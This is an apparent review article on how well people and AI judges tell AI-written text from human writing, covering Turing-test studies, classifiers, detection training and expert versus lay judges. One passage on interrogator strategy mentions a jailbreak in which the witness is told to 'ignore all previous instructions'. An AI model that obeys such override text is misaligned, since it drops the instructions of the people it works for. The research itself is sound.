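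Jones and Bergen suggest that the students had more in common with the people they were questioning, which is a more likely reason for the gap than knowledge of LLMs. A student could ask a fellow student about the latest slang or where to eat on campus, whereas Prolific workers had no shared campus to ask about. The models' instructions included facts such as which psychology courses were running, but no prompt could include everything that students know about their university.

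Students also asked more questions about logic and mathematics, while Prolific workers more often asked about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo. But students were more accurate with all but one of the strategies the researchers compared, so the difference in strategy doesn't explain much of the gap in accuracy.

Each group supplied its own human witnesses, so the design can't show whether the students were better interrogators or just had an easier job. A future test could have students question Prolific workers and vice versa. If the students' advantage came from shared campus life, it should then disappear.

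### Why self-reported knowledge didn't predict accuracy

After the last round, participants reported how familiar they were with how LLMs work and how often they used chatbots. Neither predicted accuracy in either group. The number of games completed was related to accuracy among the Prolific workers but not among the students, so the apparent practice effect from 2023 wasn't consistently replicated. Nobody told participants in these games whether their verdicts were right.

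The published version adds a replication with 205 Prolific workers and 15-minute games, in which people exchanged almost three times as many messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5, which won 59% of its games with the same persona. Llama won 56%. LLM knowledge and chatbot use again did not predict accuracy. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses transcripts from the five-minute games to test AI models as judges, restates the original null result without new evidence.

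These three failures are weaker evidence than they may seem, because each interrogator gave only four verdicts in the five-minute studies and two in the replication, too few to measure one person's skill reliably. If all 284 people in the first two studies had guessed every time, about 18 would still have had perfect scores.

Luck adds a standard deviation of 25 percentage points to an accuracy score based on only four verdicts. Suppose that interrogators' true accuracy had a standard deviation of ten points and a strong correlation of 0.5 with their reported knowledge of LLMs. Researchers could then expect to see a correlation of only about 0.19. Each of the five-minute studies would have had roughly a 60% chance of detecting it, and the replication about 50%. The chance of all three missing it would be less than one in ten. The null results therefore count against a strong link between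 skill and reported knowledge, but not against a moderate one.

These studies provide even less evidence about actual knowledge. When Zhang and colleagues tested teachers, the teachers' self-ratings had a correlation of at most 0.24 with their actual skill. If interrogators rate themselves no more accurately, a correlation of 0.5 between real knowledge and skill would appear in these studies as less than 0.05, which is too small for any of them to have detected.

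The participants may also have been too similar. Psychology students and Prolific workers probably include few people who build or study language models, and comparing weekly with daily chatbot users can't show how such people would perform. The difference between knowing nothing about language models and knowing something, which mattered in 2023, may be disappearing as more people use chatbots.

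Jones and Bergen take their results to mean that people are fairly similar in their ability to tell humans from AI, but this is hard to reconcile with the gap between their own two groups. A safer reading is that their survey questions didn't identify the better interrogators. Chatbot use also didn't consistently identify better interrogators in Zhao and colleagues' study, which split interrogators into low and high users at the midpoint of a six-point scale.

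The transcripts contain slight evidence that more practical knowledge could help. The most accurate interrogators in the five-minute games were those who typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. People who know that these tricks can disrupt a language model are more likely to think of them. But few interrogators tried them, and those who did may have been more skilful in other ways. Other questions may become less useful. Interrogators who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time in the 2024 test, but this was among the least effective strategies in the five-minute three-party games.

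### When judges have the wrong idea of AI

In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen ran a three-party test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2 (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026). They expected Finns to detect the model more often than Americans had detected models in English, because models learn from much less Finnish text, everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language, and many Finns already use AI. Rather than write a persona themselves, they asked the model to write its own instructions.

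Thirty-six people finished the experiment, each questioning a person and the model at least three times before giving a final verdict. Seventeen verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. With so few verdicts, the true rate of correct answers among people who decided could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds, so this is weak evidence that Finns can't tell the model from a person.

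Sixteen judges said at least once that an answer was human because it used colloquial Finnish. They gave this reason 23 times and were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. Guessing would have made them right about as often as wrong. They had noticed a real difference between the answers but believed that a model couldn't write casually, when its instructions told it to. Annotator 3 in the study by Russell and colleagues made the same mistake with o1-pro's informal articles, despite using ChatGPT every day.

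Judges did better when they relied on what they knew or assumed about the limits of language models. They were right more often than wrong, though there were only 24 such verdicts and the result was just short of statistical significance. Segersven and Henttonen argue that a Turing test's outcome depends partly on the judges' AI literacy, by which they mean realistic expectations of what AI can do. The colloquial Finnish example is good evidence that false expectations hurt judges' accuracy, but it doesn't show that frequent users have more realistic expectations. The researchers asked people about their use of language models when they registered, and 83% used them at least monthly. But the researchers didn't link these answers to the games, so they couldn't check whether daily users did any better.

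### Knowing the community or the person

An interrogator can also benefit from knowing a lot about what the machine is pretending to be. Before LLMs, sociologists studied this with imitation games in which members of a group tried to pick out an outsider posing as one of them. In a test among rock climbers that Segersven and Henttonen describe, a language model handled the slang and facts well but was unconvincing about physical experiences such as fear. Spotting that takes experience of climbing, which an interrogator could have without knowing anything about AI.

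The *Personal Imitation Game* applies the idea to one person. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system to imitate the paper's lead author, using ten years of the author's messages, a personality test and an autobiography. Twenty friends and colleagues then chatted with the author and the system together, and 13 (65%) identified the author. With only 20 games, the margin of error runs from 43% to 82%.

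The experiment doesn't show whether knowing someone helps an interrogator, because every interrogator had known the author for at least two years and there were no strangers for comparison. The closeness of the friendship had almost no correlation with accuracy (r = 0.11), though 20 games are too few to rule out a substantial effect. Wellyanto and colleagues cite more direct evidence from another project, the *Individual Turing Test*, in which people ranked possible replies by how likely they were to come from a particular person. AI imitations failed to convince that person's acquaintances but did far better with strangers.

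The 20 friends are also a small test of whether technical people notice AI without prompting. They included seven software engineers, six PhD students and three startup founders. The researchers had not told them that an AI would take part. When asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, 14 said they had not suspected it. The study had no less technical group for comparison, but a technical background was evidently not enough to make most of them suspicious.

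### Should the interrogators be experts?

The Loebner Prize was an annual Turing test competition that ran from 1990 to 2020, with a panel that Jones and Bergen describe as expert judges. It never awarded its grand prize, which was for a system that robustly passed. This is weak evidence that expertise helps, because the chatbots were poor by current standards and the judges might have caught them without it. A fair test of expertise would have given the same conversations to a lay panel. None of the recent tests described here used specialists in language models.

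Jones and Bergen propose recruiting experts in AI or psychology to find out whether anyone can reliably tell people from AI. They also suggest paying interrogators for correct answers and letting them practise with feedback. The science writer Philip Ball is sceptical of the AI experts, arguing in *Was the Turing test always meaningless?* that building these systems does not make people immune to being taken in by them. But he is criticising AI researchers and executives who believe that chatbots think or are conscious, and someone could be wrong about that and still be very good at recognising a chatbot's replies.

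Whether to use experts depends on what the test is for. Lay interrogators are the right choice for testing whether a chatbot could fool ordinary people online, and they fit Turing's description of the jury. Experts are more useful for testing the stronger claim that nobody can tell the machine from a person, since one interrogator who can reliably tell them apart would disprove it.

To find such a person, researchers would need to give each interrogator more games than any of these experiments did. Someone who guesses has a 2% chance of getting at least 15 out of 20 games right, while someone who is right 80% of the time has about an 80% chance. Twenty games of five minutes each take less than two hours. The researchers would then need to retest the high scorers on fresh games, as Russell and colleagues did with new articles.

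## If judges cannot tell, is AI output indistinguishable from human output?

When judges cannot tell AI output from human output, the two may still differ in ways the judges miss. In 17 of the 30 studies that Ramos reviewed, the researchers could not say with confidence that people detected AI content better than chance. Results like these don't show whether the outputs were alike or the judges missed differences. To find out, researchers have to give the same outputs to a better judge, which could be a skilled person, a language model or a statistical classifier.

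### Missing information and missed information

Zhao and colleagues call the information a text contains about its source *encoding*, and a judge's use of that information *readout*. When encoding fails, human and AI texts overlap so completely that nobody could do better than guess. When readout fails, the texts differ, but the judge overlooks the differences or draws the wrong conclusion from them.

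An ordinary Turing test records only verdicts, so it can produce a d′ near zero either because the texts don't differ detectably or because the judges miss the differences. In the study by Russell and colleagues, inexperienced readers were close to guessing, but frequent AI users classified nearly all the same articles correctly, so the inexperienced readers had missed detectable differences. Averaging can also hide judges' ability to tell texts apart when their labels conflict. The translators in Farrell's study clearly separated the AI stories from the human one but disagreed about which was which.

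One reliable judge is enough to prove that a set of AI and human texts can be told apart. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), a single informed reader judged 120 introductions to research papers, half of them by Anthropic's Claude, and was right about 108, which could hardly happen by luck. However many judges fail, another might succeed, so their failure cannot prove that the texts are indistinguishable. A judge's or classifier's accuracy is therefore a lower bound on what the best possible judge could achieve with the same texts.

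### A classifier and 3,824 people

Zhao and colleagues used answers about eight short stories from a psychological test, in which characters deceive, joke with or misunderstand one another. They kept only correct answers, so that judges couldn't identify the source by its mistakes. This left 119 pairs with one human and one GPT-4 answer, and 120 pairs with one human and one GPT-5 answer. Sixteen people judged each pair, four for each combination of answer order and instruction (find the AI answer, or find the human one). GPT-4 and GPT-5 also acted as judges, each on the pairs that contained its own answers.

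To measure encoding, the researchers scored every answer on 12 features, such as length, typos, punctuation and redundancy, and trained a simple classifier (a logistic regression) on the differences within each pair. It identified the source with 98.3% accuracy for GPT-4 and 92.5% for GPT-5. GPT-4's answers were longer and more repetitive than people's and had fewer typos. GPT-5's answers no longer stood out by length, but they had denser punctuation and still fewer typos.

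These accuracies may be slightly too high, because the paper describes using cross-validation to choose a setting of the models but not to measure their accuracy. But overfitting can't fully explain them, because a classifier of this kind would reach only about 60% with 12 features and 120 randomly labelled pairs.

To measure readout, Zhao and colleagues trained the same kind of model to predict the judges' choices instead of the true source. This shows how much weight the judges gave to each feature and in which direction. If e is the list of the classifier's weights and r the list of the judges' weights, two numbers compare them:

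overlap = Σ|eᵢ||rᵢ| / (‖e‖‖r‖)

alignment = Σeᵢrᵢ / (‖e‖‖r‖)

Overlap runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether judges relied on the informative features. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and also measures whether they interpreted those features correctly. Suppose AI answers are longer and have fewer typos, and both differences are equally informative. A judge who gives both equal weight, but thinks that typos as well as length are a sign of AI, would have an overlap of 1 and an alignment of 0.

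| Judges | Source of the AI answers | d′, finding the AI | d′, finding the human | Alignment, finding the AI | Alignment, finding the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 | 0.57 | −0.76 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

People's d′ values for GPT-5's answers correspond to being right roughly 65% of the time when looking for the AI and 56% when looking for the human. The classifier was right 92.5% of the time with the same pairs, so most of the human errors came from failing to pick up on differences that were present in the text. GPT-5 as judge did about as well as the classifier. Its d′ was around 2, and a d′ of 2.09 corresponds to being right about 91% of the time. The highest possible d′ was about 2.6, because each score rests on eight judgments of a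 pair and is corrected for extreme rates.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that people were using a rule that had worked on older models, since they still treated length as an important clue after it had stopped separating GPT-5's answers from human ones. The weights fit that explanation, but comparing the judges with the classifier is a little unfair, because the researchers trained the classifier on correctly labeled GPT-5 answers, while each person saw one pair and no examples. The classifier's success shows that someone could learn to tell these answers apart, but it doesn't show that the participants should already have known how.

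The information is also fairly superficial. Typos and punctuation partly reflect how people type in an online study, and a spellchecker would remove some of the difference. Nobody had told the models to imitate a person. The 92.5% therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 understood the stories differently from people, or that its answers would remain detectable if it were told to hide their source.

### Frequent chatbot users and the wording of the task

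Zhao and colleagues compared participants who used chatbots at least a few times a week with those who used them a few times a month or less. Frequent users had higher sensitivity (d′) only when they were looking for GPT-5's answer. With GPT-4's answers, the two groups had similar sensitivity and response bias. The supplement plots these comparisons, but the paper gives no number for the size of the advantage.

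The weights suggest a reason for this. Frequent users looking for GPT-5's answer didn't rely on length in the old way, and they interpreted punctuation and typos correctly. Zhao and colleagues think that exposure to chatbots helps people update the clues they use. This is plausible but rests on a difference in one of four comparisons. Finding an advantage in one task but not the other also doesn't show that the tasks differ unless a test compares them directly.

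The correction for extreme rates could even make one of two equally skilled groups appear better. It pulls d′ towards zero more strongly when there are fewer judgments of each pair, so the larger group would get the higher score. This would matter if frequent users outnumbered the others in the GPT-5 study.

If the wording does matter, that is odd, because each pair has one human answer and one AI answer, so finding one identifies the other. One possible explanation is that using chatbots teaches people what AI answers look like but not how strangers write when paid to answer questions. People told to find the AI would look for habits they know from chatbots, while people told to find the human might look for warmth or personality.

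Some judges may also pick whichever answer stands out, regardless of the instruction. GPT-4 did something like this, tending to choose the longer answer in both tasks, which was usually right when it had to find the AI and wrong when it had to find the human. Its d′ of −1.11 is more informative than a d′ of zero would have been, because a judge who reliably does worse than guessing has detected a real difference and misinterpreted it. Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread* that leaning towards one answer can't push sensitivity below chance, since it affects all the verdicts alike.

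The wording may also have contributed to the null results in Jones and Bergen's three-party tests. Interrogators there had to find the human, the task in which frequent chatbot users had no advantage. Researchers could test this by asking half of the interrogators to find the AI instead.

### Do judges know what they noticed?

Zhao and colleagues use the term *meta-readout* for judges' ability to report what guided their choices. They asked every judge to explain the verdict, used GPT-4o to code which features each explanation mentioned and in which direction, and compared the result with the weights behind the judges' actual choices. People judging GPT-4's answers had a fair idea of what guided them. The alignment between their explanations and choices was 0.64 when they were looking for the AI and 0.62 when they were looking for the human.

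GPT-5 was a much better judge than the people who saw the same pairs, but its explanations matched its choices less closely than theirs did, with an alignment of 0.30 in both tasks. For example, it described detail and readability as signs of AI but chose as if they were signs of a human. Anyone teaching people the clues that a good AI judge uses should therefore infer them from its verdicts rather than its explanations.

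### AI judges and Turing-test transcripts

In *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test* (1996), Stuart Watt proposed putting a machine in the interrogator's role. *Inverse Turing Bench* applies a version of this idea to 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute games first reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). An AI judge reads the interrogator's conversations with both witnesses and decides which one was human.

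GPTZero, a commercial detector, judged 89.4% of the pairs correctly when given only the witnesses' messages. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 77.9% and GPT-5.5 reached 75.9%, compared with 54.6% for the original interrogators in the same games. The persona prompt that had helped GPT-4.5 and Llama fool people also made them harder for the AI judges to identify. Claude's accuracy was 95.8% against witnesses without the persona and 59.0% against those with it. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 93.4% to 57.6%, and the human interrogators' from 68.5% to 39.9%.

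The persona did not affect GPTZero. It did poorly only on the rule-based ELIZA, which it identified 59.0% of the time, while Claude and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA every time. Without the ELIZA games, GPTZero's accuracy works out to about 93%. So the conversations in which language models "passed" contained enough information to identify the model, but the interrogators failed to use it.

This doesn't mean that the interrogators could have used it. GPTZero relies on statistical patterns that people may be unable to notice, such as how predictable each word is to a language model. The interrogators also had to think of questions and judge the replies within five minutes, whereas the AI judges read finished transcripts and benefited from the interrogators' questions. The best AI judges are newer than the AI witnesses, so they may have learned from those models' outputs during training. Their success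 is weak evidence of how well they would recognise a model released after them.

Results from older AI judges would have suggested a very different answer. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) used 500 transcripts from the 2023 public test, half of them with AI witnesses. GPT-4 classified only 36.4% of them correctly, compared with 64.8% for the original interrogators. It judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human 70.9% of the time but real people only 34.8% of the time, another case of a judge interpreting the evidence the wrong way round. A statistical detector classified 69% correctly.

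Rathi and colleagues also gave the transcripts to 109 students, who were right 48.6% of the time. Neither their knowledge of LLMs nor their use of chatbots predicted their accuracy. Each student judged 50 transcripts, which measures individual skill much better than the four verdicts per interrogator in the later games. The students did worse than the original interrogators, but the two groups came from different populations, so it isn't clear how much of the gap arose because the students couldn't ask questions.

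### When the better judge fails too

An evaluator who checks human judges against an AI judge can still get the wrong answer if the AI judge is poor. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, tested 15 models on 1,000 human texts and 15,000 AI texts. Average accuracy was 52.0% for models from 2023 and early 2024, 60.5% for the next generation and 93.7% for models from 2026. The oldest models missed more than 80% of the AI texts, so anyone relying on them would have concluded that the AI and human texts were nearly indistinguishable. But the human texts came from a public dataset, and newer models may have recognised some of them from their training.

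Laubrock avoided this problem by using chat messages that German students wrote for the study and never published. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote the AI versions, and Laubrock cut every message to 25 words. Four commercial models, including those two, labeled at most 16% of the messages as AI. Human participants could still tell the sources apart fairly well. Their ratings would put a random AI message and a random human message in the right order 82% of the time, a d′ of about 1.3. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached a d′ of 1.73.

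Even the models' failure was partly due to response bias. Claude hardly ever called a message AI, yet its confidence ratings put such pairs of human and AI messages in the right order 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings did so only 20% to 34% of the time, which means it usually rated the human message as more likely to be AI. Counting "AI" verdicts alone would have made the two models look equally unable to tell the messages apart.

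Classifiers also differ in what they can detect. On the *Inverse Turing Bench* transcripts, a classifier using only word frequencies in the witnesses' messages scored 47.0%, no better than guessing, while a small language model trained on labelled examples of the full conversations scored 78.5%. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) used 14 simple features of style to separate human texts from fully AI-written ones with over 90% accuracy for most models. The same features were much worse at separating human texts from AI-edited versions, but neural detectors could still find the editing.

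People and classifiers can even differ on which AI text is easier to detect. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) tested both on text from GPT-2, an early language model. When the model could choose only from the 40 likeliest next words, people were right 64% of the time and the best classifier 88%. When it could choose any word, people improved to 71% and the classifier fell to 79%. People noticed strange words, while the classifier relied on common words appearing too often. Tuning GPT-2 to fool human judges would therefore have made its text easier for software to detect.

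Classifiers can fail because they were trained on the wrong kind of text. Laubrock took a classifier trained on the internal states of several language models as they processed newspaper articles, and applied it to the students' chat messages. It tended to rank the human messages as more AI-like than the AI messages, and features that indicated AI writing in the articles were signs of human writing in the chats.

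## Can judges learn to detect AI output, and does the skill last?

People can learn to detect AI output, and some improve measurably after a few minutes of training. Whether the skill lasts is much less clear. One experiment retested people after two weeks and no longer found a reliable advantage, and none of the training experiments tested judges on a model released after the training.

How well future judges detect AI text depends partly on how people learn to do it. If using AI is enough, the public should get better at detection as chatbots spread. If people need feedback on their guesses, only those who regularly learn where a text came from, such as editors of AI drafts, will improve. If people need lessons, evaluators can train judges as needed, but those judges will know only the clues their teacher knew.

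### Exposure without feedback

Using AI often doesn't seem to be enough to teach people to detect its output. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) asked 254 native Czech speakers how often they used language models. Each participant then saw 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4o, and had to pick the human one. How often participants used language models did not predict their accuracy.

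Participants who repeated the task were no more accurate at the end of the session than at the start, unless they were told the answers. In the TURING study, Kalashnikova and colleagues found a learning effect of only 0.1–0.2%. Players in the 2023 Turing test were more accurate after completing more games, but they chose when to stop, so the better players may have kept playing longer.

A likely reason is that people who read AI text online rarely find out who wrote it, so they don't learn when they have guessed wrong. Chatbot users know that AI wrote the replies, but they don't often have to tell such replies apart from a person's.

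### Practice with feedback

Milička and colleagues randomly chose some participants to see the right answer after every pair. This group was right 65.1% of the time (a d′ of about 0.55), compared with 55.4% (about 0.2) for the group without feedback. Growing suspicion of AI can't explain the difference, because every pair contained one human passage and one AI passage. The odds of a right answer also rose by about 5% with each trial.

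Feedback helped partly by weakening participants' tendency to assume that the more readable passage was the human one. This assumption was usually wrong, because participants found the AI passage easier to read about 70% of the time. Several people without feedback were wrong on most pairs, a pattern that did not appear in the feedback group.

Feedback also made confidence less misleading. Average confidence was about the same in both groups, but people without feedback made the most mistakes when they were most confident, and did worse than chance at the top of the confidence scale. This pattern disappeared in the feedback group. There is weaker evidence that feedback made confidence a useful guide to accuracy, because the positive relationship between the two in that group was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

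The experiment measured accuracy during the training, so it can't show whether participants would still have the skill a week later. All the AI passages also came from one version of GPT-4o, at a setting that makes its output as predictable as possible. In one passage, a mushroom expert starts four sentences in a row with "I love". Participants may have learned to spot patterns like this, which might not appear with other models or settings.

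Ten rounds of feedback did not improve people's detection of AI images in one experiment. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, assigned 1,200 Americans to one of five kinds of training or to a control group. People who practised on ten images with feedback then identified 60.0% of AI images, compared with 61.3% in the control group. Ten examples may be too few, since the feedback group in the Czech study did consistently better only in the second half of the session.

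Motivation may matter too. *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) had students on an AI course read passages that began as human writing and guess the sentence where a language model took over. The students saw the answer after every round. One class received extra credit just for taking part, and its scores did not improve with practice (a correlation of −0.06). The other class received a detailed guide and earned credit based on its scores, which did improve (0.42).

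This design can't separate the effect of the guide from that of the reward. The students may also have raised their scores by learning to wait a little longer before guessing, without getting better at detection, because a guess slightly after the right sentence earned partial credit and a guess before it earned nothing.

### Lessons in what to look for

Early attempts to teach people the signs of machine writing had small effects. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, gave 1,170 crowdworkers one of three brief lessons before they judged five texts each, some by people and some by GPT-3. Untrained workers had been right 50% of the time. Accuracy was 52% with written instructions, 53% with practice on pairs of texts, and 55% with practice on three single texts with explanations. Only the gain to 55% was statistically significant, and it wasn't significant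 for stories, news or recipes separately.

Teaching people to detect AI images has worked better. Geissler and colleagues found that written tips about common errors, such as merged fingers and impossible shadows, raised detection of AI images from 61.3% to 68.8%. The same tips with example pictures raised it to 74.3%. A general explanation of how image generators work did not improve detection significantly.

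*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, alongside ordinary participants. The five-minute training pointed out flaws in AI faces and included ten practice faces with feedback. Super-recognisers performed at chance without training and clearly above chance with it. Ordinary participants performed below chance without training and at chance with it, so training seems to have removed their systematic errors without teaching them to tell AI faces from real ones. Trained participants also took nearly twice as long over each face, so some of the gain may have come from looking more carefully. The researchers recruited the trained and untrained groups separately instead of assigning people at random.

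In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 analysts a 30-minute lesson. Each analyst judged one set of images before the lesson and another afterwards, and some saw the sets in the opposite order. The paper reports a gain of nine percentage points, driven by a 14-point improvement on real images. But these figures compare one group's improvement with the other's, and both groups had the lesson, so they don't measure its effect.

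Based on the paper's regression results, accuracy on the same images rose by about 5.5 points after the lesson, with gains of about eight points on AI images and three on real ones. The increase in d′ comes from a separate calculation, so this problem doesn't affect it. But the study had no untrained group, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

### Better judgment or more suspicion?

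Most of these lessons made judges both better at telling AI output from human work and more inclined to answer "AI". The figures for Clark and colleagues and for Geissler and colleagues are approximate because they come from published group averages.

| Training | Compared with | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, single texts with explanations | Untrained crowdworkers | +0.3 | −0.2 |
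| Clark and colleagues, pairs of texts with explanations | Untrained crowdworkers | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Geissler and colleagues, tips with example pictures | Untrained participants | +0.2 | −0.25 |
| Gray and colleagues, super-recognisers | Untrained super-recognisers | +0.71 | −0.34 |
| Gray and colleagues, ordinary participants | Untrained participants | +0.42 | −0.35 |
| Kamali and colleagues, analysts | The same analysts before the lesson | +0.36 | −0.12 |

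The lesson with pairs of GPT-3 and human texts mainly made judges more suspicious. It raised the true positive rate from about 36% to 50%, but also raised the false positive rate from about 35% to 45%. Suspicion does not fully explain the improvement with faces. In a second experiment, Gray and colleagues showed new participants one real and one AI face side by side, and training still improved d′ by 0.39 for super-recognisers and 0.23 for ordinary participants.

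Some extra suspicion may be useful. The untrained judges in the first three studies leaned towards "human" or "real" (c was about 0.35), so the training brought them closer to neutral, which helps in a test where half the items are AI-made. But it would lead a teacher whose students mostly write their own essays to make more false accusations.

Geissler and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that the training did not make people more sceptical of real images. Accuracy on real images was 84% in the control group and 80% after the tips with pictures. The margin of error runs from a gain of about one point to a loss of nine, and the researchers' own test for "no meaningful change" was inconclusive. The drawback is clearer in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues, 2025). According to Kamali and colleagues, its training improved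 people's detection of AI faces but made them less accurate on real ones.

Lessons can also raise judges' confidence more than their accuracy. After the most successful lesson Clark and colleagues tested, the share of "definitely" answers rose from about 50% to 65%, while accuracy rose by five percentage points.

The two-week retest by Geissler and colleagues is the best available evidence on how long the benefits of training last. At the retest, people who had seen the tips with pictures identified 68.4% of AI images, compared with 63.5% in the control group. Their lead had shrunk from 13 points to about five and was no longer statistically significant. With roughly 130 people in each group, the margin of error was also about five points, so the training may or may not have had a lasting effect.

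### How clues expire

Judges can get worse at detecting AI text even if they remember every clue they have learned, because clues that work on one model may not work on another. Clark and colleagues gave untrained crowdworkers texts from either GPT-2 or GPT-3, mixed with the same human texts. Accuracy was 58% with GPT-2 but 50% with GPT-3. The workers came from the same pool, so the difference came from the models. Confidence was about the same with both, which suggests that workers did not notice that their clues failed on GPT-3.

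Images from newer generators have also been harder to detect. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes an experiment by Högemann and colleagues in which detection rates fell substantially for images from more advanced models. In an earlier study, super-recognisers detected StyleGAN2 faces at better than chance, but the untrained super-recognisers tested by Gray and colleagues did not beat chance on faces from the newer StyleGAN3. This second comparison is less controlled because the two studies used different people and pictures.

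Writers can also remove clues of AI use. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of about 1.3 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between 2018 and 2024. Words such as "delve" and "intricate" became more common after ChatGPT appeared, then began to decline around April 2024, soon after researchers publicly identified them as signs of AI writing. "Significant", a less conspicuous word that ChatGPT also uses often, kept becoming more common. The most likely explanation is that writers kept using AI but cut the words that might reveal it.

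Other researchers attributed the decline to the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that it started too early for that. This is a good argument about the start of the decline, but newer models may still have contributed later. Removing the words is easy. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o mini to avoid four of them, it used them much less, though it didn't stop completely.

A clue also becomes less reliable when people adopt it. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) cites research that found traces of AI wording in student essays and in speech. A judge who relies on such wording will miss more AI texts as models and their users drop it, and will mistake more human writing for AI output as people pick it up. Detection software may have a similar problem. According to TechRadar's *The disguise becomes part of the answer key*, it may learn to treat AI-influenced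 prose as normal human writing if its training data includes recent papers.

New clues to AI writing do appear. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) examines the rise of antithesis, the pairing of contrasting ideas, in papers on language technology. But if that habit becomes well known, writers can remove it too.

### Writers who expect scrutiny

People who expect someone to check their work for AI may use AI differently, which would make detection harder even with the same model. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces about remote work with help from a chatbot, and warned 12 of them that an AI detector would analyse the result. Another 251 people then compared pieces by warned and unwarned writers and picked the one they thought a human had written. They chose the warned writer's piece 54% of the time.

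This is only weak evidence that the warning worked. Tabach's significance test treats the 1,999 comparisons as independent, but they involved only 41 pieces, each appearing almost 100 times on average. One or two people in the warned group whose pieces sounded unusually natural could have produced the difference. Tabach also found no measurable difference in style between the groups, and most of the submitted text in both matched the chatbot's replies word for word. The changes in scientific abstracts are better evidence that writers adapt, though nobody assigned those writers to receive a warning.

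### Testing judges on later models

A convincing test of lasting skill would train judges on one model and test them on another released months later. The experiments by Clark, Milička, Gray and their colleagues each used the same model or generator for training and testing. Geissler and colleagues took most of their teaching examples from DALL-E 3 but included Midjourney images in the test. Their results suggest lessons can carry over between generators of the same period.

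Russell and colleagues came closest to testing whether the skill lasts. Their five expert readers had learned from earlier models and then judged articles by o1-pro, which had only recently come out. Four of them caught about 95% of these articles on average, so they could still detect the output of at least one new model. The fifth, Annotator 3, missed most of the articles.

It is also unclear whether the public is getting better or worse at detecting AI output. No study appears to have given the same texts to comparable samples of people in different years. Comparing published detection rates doesn't answer the question, because the studies differ in their texts, models, languages and participants. Milička and colleagues call earlier experiments "incomparable in almost every aspect". A lower detection rate in a later study could be due to better models, less experienced judges or harder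 texts.

A detection rate remains useful only if researchers publish it with the date of the judging, the exact model version, and the AI output the judges had most recently used or trained on. Without that last detail, a low rate for a new model could mean either that its writing is hard to distinguish from a person's or that the judges were still looking for patterns typical of an older model.

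## Do experts and ordinary readers prefer different AI outputs?

Experts and ordinary readers often prefer different AI outputs, but the size of the gap depends on the system they are judging. When three chatbots imitated well-known authors from a prompt, trained writers chose the AI version over a human one about 27% of the time, and general readers chose it about 57% of the time. After one of the models was trained on the authors' books, those figures rose to 58% and 70%. In these studies, "expert" nearly always means someone who knows the subject well, rather than someone familiar with LLMs.

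### The claim of human parity in translation

Machine translation researchers faced this problem before ChatGPT. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that a Microsoft system had matched human translators. It defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores people gave to human and machine translations. The judges were bilingual crowdworkers who scored single sentences, in random order, from 0 to 100. Poor judges make parity easier to reach under this definition, because careless or unskilled scoring adds noise that makes a real difference harder to detect.

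Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, repeated the comparison with two professional translators and three bilingual researchers in language technology. The judges ranked the human translation against Microsoft's and Google Translate's, and could see the neighbouring sentences. The translators rated the human translation clearly above Microsoft's, by 2.25 to 1.20 on a scale calculated from the rankings. The gap was smaller among the researchers, at 1.32 to 0.94, and was not statistically significant even though they made more judgments.

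The translators also agreed with each other more often. A common measure of agreement is kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ, a measure of agreement between judges, is 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The translators' κ was 0.25 and the researchers' was 0.13, both low. With only five judges, some of the difference between the groups may also come from the individuals rather than their professions.

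The parity claim had another weakness. About half of the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler than original Chinese. Microsoft's system scored slightly higher than the human translation on these sentences, but the difference was not significant. Toral and colleagues excluded these sentences when they compared translators with researchers.

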